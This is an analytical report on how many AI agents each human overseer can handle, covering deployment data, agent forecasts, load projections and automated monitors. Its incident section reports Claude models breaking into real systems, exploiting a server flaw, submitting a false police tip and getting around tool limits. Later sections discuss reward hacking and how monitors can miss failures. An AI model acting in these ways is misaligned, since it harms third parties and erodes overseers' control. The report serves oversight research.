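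For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic can see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. These figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes identified a person where there was none, though a company may also review the finished work in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

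Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. If people reviewed just those, they would see one action in 125, but this would require recognising in advance which actions cannot be undone.

Evidence from other companies' products is thinner. Anthropic cites Sarkar (2025), in which experienced developers were more likely to accept agent-written code. This is consistent with the rise in automatic approval, but it does not show whether those developers checked the code less or had learned to give better instructions.

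### Short runs and human checks in deployed systems

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It draws on a survey of people who build agents, conducted between July and October 2025, and on interviews with 20 teams between April and November. Of the 306 valid survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use, most often in technology, finance and corporate services.

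Most teams gave their agents little autonomy. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one team's agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks.

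Pan and colleagues also write that 74% of the systems depend primarily on human evaluation, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The 31 respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share of teams that use human evaluation at all, whether during development or to check live work. An AI model acted as a judge in 52% of cases, usually alongside people. With a random sample of 31, the true share using human evaluation could be anywhere from 57% to 86%. This sample was not random, because respondents came largely from the researchers' events, courses and professional networks.

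In many of these systems the user does the final check. At one company, an agent recommends a repair to a live computer system and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. The number of people checking then grows with the number of users, so the agent-to-overseer ratio can stay near one even if the company runs thousands of agents. But some of these users are not overseers. Outside customers made up 40% of the main users, and a customer may have no duty to check an agent's answer and no power to stop the agent.

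Two thirds of respondents could tolerate a response time of minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams could run their agents in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Waiting for human review does little harm in such work, but a batch delivers all its results at once. A reviewer who arrives in the morning to 60 results that each need two minutes starts the day with two hours of reviewing.

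These data are now more than a year old, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They suspect that developers will keep choosing to build in frequent human intervention. The Claude Code logs, which extend a few months later, support this for typical use, where turns remained short, but not for the most ambitious use, where the longest turns nearly doubled in about three months. One source counts steps and the other minutes, so comparing them cannot show a trend. By the autumn of 2026, though, some projects had gone far beyond ten-step limits.

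### Dozens of agents and one researcher

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, did the work in 24 days.

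Nobody could have supervised the Fermat project by reading all of the agents' work. If 36 agents had run around the clock for 11 days while the researcher worked ten hours a day, the researcher would have had 42 seconds for each hour of agent work. That is far too little time to observe an agent's intermediate steps under the conditions for oversight that Passi and Singh set out.

The ratio was workable because a program checked the mathematics. In a formal proof, every step has to follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A proof checker such as Lean tests each step and rejects the proof if one fails, so an agent can make thousands of mistakes without any of them reaching the finished proof, and a person does not have to look for them.

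People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend and that the agents have not added an assumption that makes the theorem easy. This takes the same time whether ten agents wrote the proof or a hundred. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but the classification of finite simple groups takes much longer to state because it has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in a definition could leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The researcher also has to divide up the work and help agents that are stuck, which takes longer with more agents.

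A checker can be more reliable than expert readers. The Axiom project exposed errors, mostly minor, that specialists had missed in the published arguments. With such a checker, adding agents increases output without lowering the standard of checking.

Few other jobs have a check of this kind. An insurer cannot write a formal statement of a correctly handled claim and have a program confirm it. Pan and colleagues report that the team with the insurance-approval agent learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. Software can be partly checked, since tests catch many errors automatically but miss silent defects like those in *Looks Fine to Me*. Only one of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let its agent explore without a fixed plan, and that team confined the agent to an isolated environment and tested its changes automatically before using them.

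Even in mathematics, the checker examines only the proof, and an agent could deliver a valid one after breaking into a server to get more computing power. The ratio of dozens to one is therefore better evidence about checking results than about whether one person can notice what dozens of agents do while they work, for which it is much weaker evidence.

### How long unintended actions went unnoticed

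Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes incidents in which Claude models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits.

In the best-known case, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The test's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything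 destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mainly from police statements. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and ended the testing that day. It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police email system had marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. The spam filter, not an Anthropic safeguard, limited the harm in this case, although Anthropic describes the impact of its incidents as minimal.

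Two groups of earlier incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, after an incident at another AI company, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had reached the open internet and broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case that the search had missed. Staff came across the relevant transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

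| Incident | Date | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | About 7 months |
| Earliest of the first three break-ins | April | July | About 3 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

Such delays allow a mistake to recur. Novaknown, citing other news outlets, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had noticed the May application and prohibited form submissions in all such tests, the police tip and the other 19 applications could have been avoided.

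### Too many agents, or nobody assigned to look

Anthropic has not published how many agents ran in these tests or how many people were responsible for them, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio. The published facts are more consistent with nobody being assigned to watch the agents than with an overseer having too many to watch. The police-tip test ran automatically, and nothing in the accounts suggests that a person was watching it. The tip came to light in a review of old transcripts, which began with cybersecurity tests and covered tests considered less risky last. If nobody was assigned, the ratio's denominator is zero, and halving the number of agents would still have left the rest unwatched.

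The break-ins also suggest a gap in responsibility. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run the tests. Anthropic says each of the four cases involved a single instance of Claude, so they did not result from agents misleading one another.

The number of agents still mattered in two ways. First, more agents produced more material to search. Anthropic says it relied on AI agents for the July search partly because there were so many transcripts. That search missed the fourth break-in. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 working years. No realistic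 increase in staff would have let people read them all, so what people found depended on how well the software chose.

The other is exposure. The expected number of failures before anyone notices is:

failures before detection = agents × failures per agent per day × days until detection

Suppose 100 agents each finish 24 tasks a day and one task in 10,000 ends in a false submission. They would make about 17 false submissions in 72 days, and 200 agents would make about 35. If someone detects the first false submission within a day and stops the test, there will probably be only one in either case. Prompt detection would therefore have helped far more than a smaller fleet, although a larger fleet makes more false submissions during each day of delay.

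Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also responds when a model unexpectedly gains internet access. The company announced the classifier in late August, after the police tip, but it might not have caught the tip anyway, because that agent was supposed to be online. In October, Anthropic also cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

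### What the records leave out

These reports include only incidents that somebody eventually found. The July search found three of the four break-ins now known, and the wider search, which looked for signs of internet access, found no others as severe. That is reassuring about break-ins but is little evidence about less visible failures, such as a wrong figure in a document that nobody checked. Researchers could estimate how many failures such a search misses by planting some deliberately, as they can with human reviewers.

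Logs can also record the wrong cause for a failure. Wang and colleagues examined a public collection of failed test runs that included 58 by Magentic-One. In 26 of those, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the runs had mostly blamed one of the other agents. An overseer working from such a record would look for a fault in an agent that had done nothing wrong.

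These records contain almost no data on how many agents each person oversees. Anthropic can link a user's actions within Claude Code but does not report how many agents each user runs at once, and it has no reliable way to group other companies' tool calls into sessions. Pan and colleagues asked about steps and evaluation methods, but not about the number of agents per person. The Fermat project has a clear ratio, but one successful project cannot show how often projects with that ratio fail, and companies have little reason to announce projects they abandoned.

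The sources also report only selected cases. Pan and colleagues studied systems that had reached pilot or production use, so their sample excludes agents that failed earlier, perhaps because nobody could supervise them. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations affected in October, partly at their request, and gave less detail as a result. It still disclosed more than it had to, and a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will report more incidents than one that does not. A count of published incidents may therefore rise because oversight has improved, so forecasters cannot use it by itself to test whether higher ratios cause more harm.

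## Surveys and forecasts of how many agents will be deployed

Logs and incident reports contain little information about the total number of AI agents, so people who write about future numbers mostly quote market research firms. The most repeated forecasts are 1.3 billion agents worldwide by 2028 and an average of 150,000 in each giant company. Surveys of businesses suggest that AI is spreading much more slowly, partly because they measure something other than the number of agents.

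### Where the headline forecasts come from

The figure of 1.3 billion agents comes from a short, Microsoft-sponsored paper that the market research firm IDC wrote in May 2025. Microsoft (2025) quoted it that November when launching Agent 365, a product for tracking agents. The announcement doesn't define an agent or explain how IDC arrived at the number. Microsoft sells more of this product if customers expect to have many agents, which is a reason to check the figure but not evidence that it is wrong.

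IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), a more detailed forecast published in December, projects more than one billion "actively deployed" agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. On its Chinese website, IDC puts the number of active agents at 28.6 million in 2025 and 2.2 billion in 2030, which is growth of 139% a year. IDC counts agents built into other software, standalone products, agents that employees assemble with little or no code, and agents that developers build from scratch for one purpose.

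The newer forecast reaches one billion agents later than the older, sponsored one. If the number of agents grew by a steady 139% a year, 28.6 million would become about 390 million in 2028, less than a third of the sponsored forecast's 1.3 billion. Growth may not be steady and the definitions may differ, but the same firm produced both forecasts within seven months. Microsoft was still quoting the older one in March 2026.

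IDC also expects each agent to do far more. Its figures imply about four tasks per agent per day in 2025 and more than 500 in 2030. The number of agents would grow 77-fold and the number of tasks about 9,400-fold. If tasks create most of the requests and mistakes that reach overseers, IDC's forecast implies that overseers' workload will grow much faster than the number of agents.

IDC projects that agents will carry out 217 billion actions a day in 2029 using 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls", which looks implausible. That is about 17 tokens per action, and a token is a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Google's models alone were already processing more than 30 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, according to figures in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. IDC's unit may mix tokens with calls to other software, but the mismatch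 is a reason to treat the rest of its model cautiously.

Gartner (2026) predicted in April that the average Global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner sells research and advice to executives, and it published the forecast on the day of its conference in London, along with six steps for controlling "agent sprawl".

Gartner's starting figure for 2025 is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own count. Microsoft, one of the 500 companies, reported more than 500,000 agents in March 2026, which alone would put the group's average above 1,000. Either the number of agents grew enormously within months, or Gartner's 2025 figure leaves out most of the simple assistants that employees configure for themselves. If the 2028 figure includes them, part of the predicted 10,000-fold growth comes from a change in what counts as an agent.

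Gartner (2025) also forecast a ratio, predicting that agents will outnumber human sellers ten to one by 2028, although fewer than 40% of sellers will say that agents have made them more productive. Gartner (2026) repeated both numbers in July. This is not an agent-to-overseer ratio, because the sellers may not oversee the agents.

Gartner expects companies to cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, according to Enterprise DNA's list of AI statistics. A count of every agent that companies have ever set up would therefore overstate the number still in use.

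### How many of Microsoft's agents are working

Microsoft reported having over 500,000 agents of its own in *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* (March 2026). Cyber Magazine (2026) gives Microsoft's workforce as 228,000, so the company had at least 2.2 agents per employee.

Most of Microsoft's agents were doing very little. Over the previous 28 days, the agents had produced about 65,000 responses a day for employees, or one per agent roughly every eight days. If each response took a minute and all of them fell within an eight-hour working day, an average of about 135 agents would have been running at a time. If each took ten minutes, about 1,350 would have been running, or one for every 170 employees. The true number could be higher because these figures may not include agents that work in the background without answering anyone.

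In an earlier post, Microsoft put the total at more than 100,000. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since Agent 365 collects records of agents from many platforms. Within two months, its registry listed tens of millions of customers' agents, about as many as IDC estimated were active worldwide in 2025, though the registry also includes agents that nobody uses.

Microsoft's security report *Cyber Pulse* uses a stricter definition. An agent is active if it is in production and either someone has used it or it has run by itself at least once in the past 28 days. By this definition, over 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with Microsoft's low-code tools in November 2025, though a single agent used once would be enough for a company to qualify.

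Active agents in Microsoft 365 increased 15-fold in a year, and 18-fold in large enterprises, according to an online summary of Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026). This growth is much faster than IDC's figure of 2.4-fold a year, but the Microsoft figure covers only that company's own products.

Even a careful company could give more than one count of its agents. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) describes a "people agent" that answers staff questions at the research firm Kantar and is itself a system of about 10 agents. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, has built more than 900 agents, but Microsoft does not report how many run at once. The table shows how much the units used to count agents differ.

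| Figure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, July 2026 | Over 30 million | Paid licences, each for one person |
| Agents in Microsoft's own registry, March 2026 | Over 500,000 | Recorded agents, used or not |
| Agents running at once at Microsoft, March 2026 | Perhaps 135 to 1,350 | Running instances, estimated from daily responses |
| IDC's estimate for 2025 | 28.6 million | Active agents of four types |
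| Gartner's forecast for 2028 | Over 150,000 per company | Agents "in use" |

### Slower growth in business surveys

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about whether they use AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share reached 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October, up from 17.3% the previous November. These figures cover any use of AI, so the share of businesses that use agents is presumably lower.

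The share of businesses using AI grew by about 40% in eleven months, while Microsoft's count of active agents grew 15-fold in a year. Both figures can be right, because a business that goes from one agent to a thousand still counts as one business.

Large employers are also more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted Census data up to October 2026, in which 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI.

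Surveys of executives and workers give higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* describes an even wider gap, between about 9% of firms in an earlier Census survey and 72% in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

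A survey that gives every business equal weight will produce a low estimate of AI use because most businesses are small. Workers may also use AI without their employer reporting it. Neither business surveys nor worker surveys measure how many agents anyone runs. The closest figure in this group is from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, which reports that one in five American workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people.

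IDC, which surveyed companies about agents specifically, found that 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese enterprises had put agents into production by December 2025. The US figure is more than twice the share of all US businesses that used any AI at the time, so IDC's sample must lean heavily towards large companies. In April, *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) presented IDC's forecast of a billion agents alongside survey results in which many enterprises were still evaluating or piloting them.

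### An upper limit from computing power

Every running agent needs computer chips, so forecasters can estimate a maximum without relying on companies' definitions:

maximum agents at once = chips available ÷ chips needed to run one agent

Epoch AI made an estimate of this kind for OpenAI in autumn 2025. It measured the result in "digital workers", meaning enough AI output to match one person's working day on tasks that AI can already do. The calculation has four steps:

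1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, enough for about 10^25 calculations a day.
2. GPT-5 needed between 100 and 600 billion calculations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's message numbers suggested about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 19 trillion.
3. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by this gives 80 million workers.
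4. On software tasks that take a person an hour, however, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the last two steps into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, mostly because nobody knows how many AI tokens equal an hour of human work.

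Other methods also give very different answers. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimated that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models can already do. For OpenAI's 480,000 chips, that comes to about 2.9 million workers. Epoch AI notes that comparing the chips' computing power with that of a human brain gives only about 100,000.

The number of digital workers differs from the number of agents running at once. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each agent produced 50 tokens a second continuously, OpenAI's chips could run about 4.4 million agents, or nine per chip, provided that nobody used ChatGPT for anything else. If agents spent nine tenths of their time waiting for web pages, test results or people, the limit would be 44 million. An agent that is only waiting uses almost no computing power, so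 the number of chips limits how much work agents can do but not how many agents can exist.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents. At nine agents per chip, that could run about 180 million agents continuously. If each of the 217 billion daily actions in IDC's forecast for 2029 took a minute, about 150 million agents would be running at a time. The chip supply therefore doesn't rule out IDC's forecast, but agents would use most of the world's AI computing power under these assumptions.

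The limit also rises quickly. In *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that drop came entirely from needing less computing per task, chips that can run 7 million digital workers today could run about 90 million a year later. Companies will probably use much of the saving to run more capable models, so the number of agents should grow more slowly than this.

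### Nobody seems to count overseers

Epoch AI notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no web page with a count of AI employees. No agency, survey or large company appears to publish a count of the people who oversee AI employees either.

RCPmag's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that Microsoft is dividing responsibility for its agents among AI administrators, administrators of agents' identities, and teams for security, compliance and governance, but it doesn't say how many people are in any of these groups. Spending ten minutes on each of 500,000 agents would take one person about 46 years of full-time work. Because manual review is impractical at that scale, Microsoft uses software to identify which agents deserve attention, based on their permissions, connections and use.

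Microsoft's registry could help fill the gap because it records each agent's owner and shows which agents have none. A company could use it to calculate the number of agents per owner and to see whether responsibility for thousands of agents rests with a few people or with nobody. The number of agents per owner would still not be the agent-to-overseer ratio.

Forecasts of how many people will oversee agents are vague. Gartner (2025) predicts that at least half of knowledge workers will develop new skills by 2029 to work with, govern or create agents. That group combines users, builders and overseers, so a person who asks an agent for a sales figure would count the same as someone who can shut it down.

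Total employment is easier to predict. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5%. If companies assigned a constant share of their staff to oversight, the number of overseers would hardly change in that time, while the number of agents would grow almost 14-fold at IDC's growth rate. But the share may change, since a company that assigns one employee in a thousand to oversee agents could assign one in a hundred without hiring anyone.

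### How earlier forecasts have fared

Businesses have become fairly good at predicting whether they will use AI in six months. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared predictions in the Census survey with later use. Adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to expectations. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

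This kind of forecast is easy because each business predicts its own answer to a yes-or-no question a few months ahead. Someone who assumed in November 2025 that the national share would still be 17.3% eleven months later would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.4.

Changes in a survey's wording can cause larger forecasting errors than changes in behaviour. In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). In Willison's chart, use among the largest businesses was about 13% in September 2025 and 40.7% in October 2026. A forecaster who missed the change in wording would conclude that use had tripled in a year.

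Most forecasts of the number of agents are not yet due. In one that almost is, Gartner predicted in August 2025 that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. IDC expects a similar share to have agentic automation by 2027. There seems to be no count that could test these forecasts, and anyone making one would first have to decide which programs are enterprise applications and which of their features are agents.

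The evidence supports the following judgements about what forecasters can predict to within a factor of two.

| Quantity | Predictable within a factor of two? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US businesses using AI, a year ahead | Yes | It changes slowly, and the Census Bureau measures it every two weeks |
| Total employment at large firms, three years ahead | Usually | Executives and employees both expect changes of under 1% from AI |
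| Active agents on one company's platform | About three months ahead if growth stops or continues | At 15-fold growth a year, the number doubles about every three months |
| Active agents worldwide in 2028 | No | IDC's own figures differ by about a factor of three |
| Agents running at once worldwide | No | Nobody publishes a count, and the hardware sets only a loose limit |
| People assigned to oversee agents | No | There is no starting figure |

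A forecast of the agent-to-overseer ratio depends on estimates of both running agents and overseers, so their errors can multiply. If the estimate of running agents is three times too high and the estimate of overseers is half the true number, the predicted ratio will be six times too high. The task is much easier for a single company, which can count its own agents and overseers.

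## Projecting the load on overseers

A company that counts its own agents and overseers can calculate its ratio, but its oversight load also depends on how often each agent escalates and how long each review takes. A projection therefore needs four estimates, each written as a multiplier, so that 2 means a doubling:

change in load = change in agents × change in escalations per agent × change in review time ÷ change in overseers

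Suppose that over a year the number of agents doubles, the number of overseers grows by 10%, each agent escalates half as often, and reviews take 50% longer because the remaining questions are harder. The ratio of agents to overseers then rises by 82% (2 ÷ 1.1 = 1.82), while the load on each overseer rises by only 36% (2 × 0.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.1 = 1.36). The table applies these changes to an invented team.

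| | Now | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 100 | 200 |
| Overseers on duty | 10 | 11 |
| Time between one agent's escalations | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Review time | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Agent-to-overseer ratio | 10 | 18.2 |
| Oversight load | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Mean wait, separate queues | 4 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Mean wait, one shared queue | 6 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Time left to inspect each agent, per hour | 2 minutes | 18 seconds |

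The 36% rise is so harmful here because the team started just below the 70% threshold. If the load had started at 0.3, the same changes would raise it to 0.41, and the overseers might barely notice. To keep the load at 0.67, this team would need 15 overseers a year from now instead of 11.

A 10% error in any of the four estimates shifts the projected load by about 10%, so the least certain estimate adds the most uncertainty to the projection. For many companies that will be review time, because nobody knows how much it increases as agents' tasks get longer.

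### Longer tasks and longer reviews

The best data on task length come from METR. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

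Suppose the time between an agent's escalations grows as fast as its time horizon. Suppose also that review time grows as task length to the power b. If b is 0, a long task takes no longer to review than a short one. If b is 0.5, a task four times as long takes twice as long to review, and if b is 1, it takes four times as long. The load that each agent creates is its review time divided by the time between its escalations, so:

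change in load per agent = (change in task length)^(b − 1)

If tasks become ten times longer, the load per agent falls to a tenth when b is 0, falls to about a third when b is 0.5, and stays the same when b is 1. The next table combines these results with different growth rates for the number of agents, assuming 10% more overseers. Each figure is the load after a year as a multiple of today's load.

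| Growth in agents | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 2.4-fold, as in IDC's forecast | 0.22 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 15-fold, as in Microsoft 365 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 14 |

If the number of agents doubles, the load falls as long as b is below about 0.74. If the number grows 15-fold, the load rises even when longer tasks take no extra time to review. Microsoft's figure is for active agents, though, and the number running at once may have grown more slowly.

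The growth rate of time horizons affects the load less than b does. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or sevenfold growth a year. At that rate, with twice as many agents and a b of 0.5, the load would fall to 0.69 of its present level instead of 0.57. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

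Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters should therefore be careful about extending the early part of the trend.

The assumption about escalations is weaker than the trend. In Anthropic's logs of Claude Code, only the longest turns grew longer, so the load per agent may have fallen for the most ambitious users and stayed the same for typical ones.

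### The evidence on b

No study appears to have measured b, but some kinds of work suggest a rough range. The value is close to 0 where a program checks the result, as with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and probably close to 1 where the overseer has to read the log, since the log grows with the number of steps.

METR still needs people to review runs that are scored automatically. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs needed to evaluate a model should in theory take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The delay comes partly from software that breaks and partly from people examining suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a passing score without properly doing the task. METR doesn't report how this checking time varies with task length, so its account gives no value for b.

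Work that depends on judgement has no automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers had to judge the designs themselves and found none useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so an AI reviewer might not save much human time on such work.

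A company could estimate b from its own records by comparing the review times of short and long tasks:

b = log(ratio of review times) ÷ log(ratio of task lengths)

If one-hour tasks take 10 minutes to review and 16-hour tasks take 30 minutes, b is log 3 ÷ log 16, or about 0.4. That estimate is too low if overloaded reviewers skim the long tasks. If they would need an hour to catch the same share of errors as in the short tasks, b is about 0.65. To correct for skimming, the company would have to plant errors in tasks of every length and compare review times at equal catch rates.

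### Why a time horizon is not a safe neglect time

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR says it should not be read as the agent's neglect time, the period for which an overseer can safely leave it alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish, or fail, a ten-hour task within two or three hours.

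The more serious problem is that the horizon is set at a 50% success rate, so a manager who gave every agent a task as long as its horizon would get a failure about half the time. The failures would also be spread unevenly across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who knew which tasks the agent always completed and which it always failed could leave it alone on the former and not assign it the latter, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

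Horizons are far shorter when the required success rate is higher. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Suppose a model with that horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, about 5.4 hours. On the kind of curve that METR fits, its success rate would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure is an illustration, because METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, so the trend can still help project change even though the 50% figure is useless as a time limit.

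Ordinary work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the load per agent will fall more slowly on real work than in the projection.

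Finally, success on a 20-hour task does not rule out harm along the way, such as a false form submitted in the second hour.

### Automated monitors multiply attention

Companies can also reduce the load by using an automated monitor, often an AI model, to check agents' actions and select which ones people review. If the monitor selects one action in a thousand, each overseer can nominally cover a thousand times as many actions.

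The multiplier can be very large. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitor analysed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in five months. About 1,000 raised a moderate-severity alert that required human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none raised the most severe alert. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, people had to review one run in 20,000. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take one person about a month of work, while spending one minute on every run would take more than 160 working years.

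The multiplier of 20,000 measures how much work the monitor removed, and it would be the same even if the monitor missed half of the real problems. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed real problems in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a newer system with four automated layers in front of the human response:

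- probes that read a model's internal activity;
- a model that reviews behaviour;
- an agent that investigates;
- a further automated investigation.

If each layer passes on only what it finds suspicious, including 95% of the real failures it receives, 81% of the failures reach a person after four layers. Doubling the number of overseers would not help catch the other 19%. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and samples of current traffic. The samples are the most useful for estimating how many failures are missed, since recorded incidents include only those that somebody found.

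Many monitors read a model's output and written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, warns that this may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already uses monitors in production that draw on models' internal activity, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

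Monitors can also share faults with the agents they watch. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may accept a mistake for the same reason the agent made it. Monitors can share faults with each other too. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures will both miss the same failure 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they have the same blind spots.

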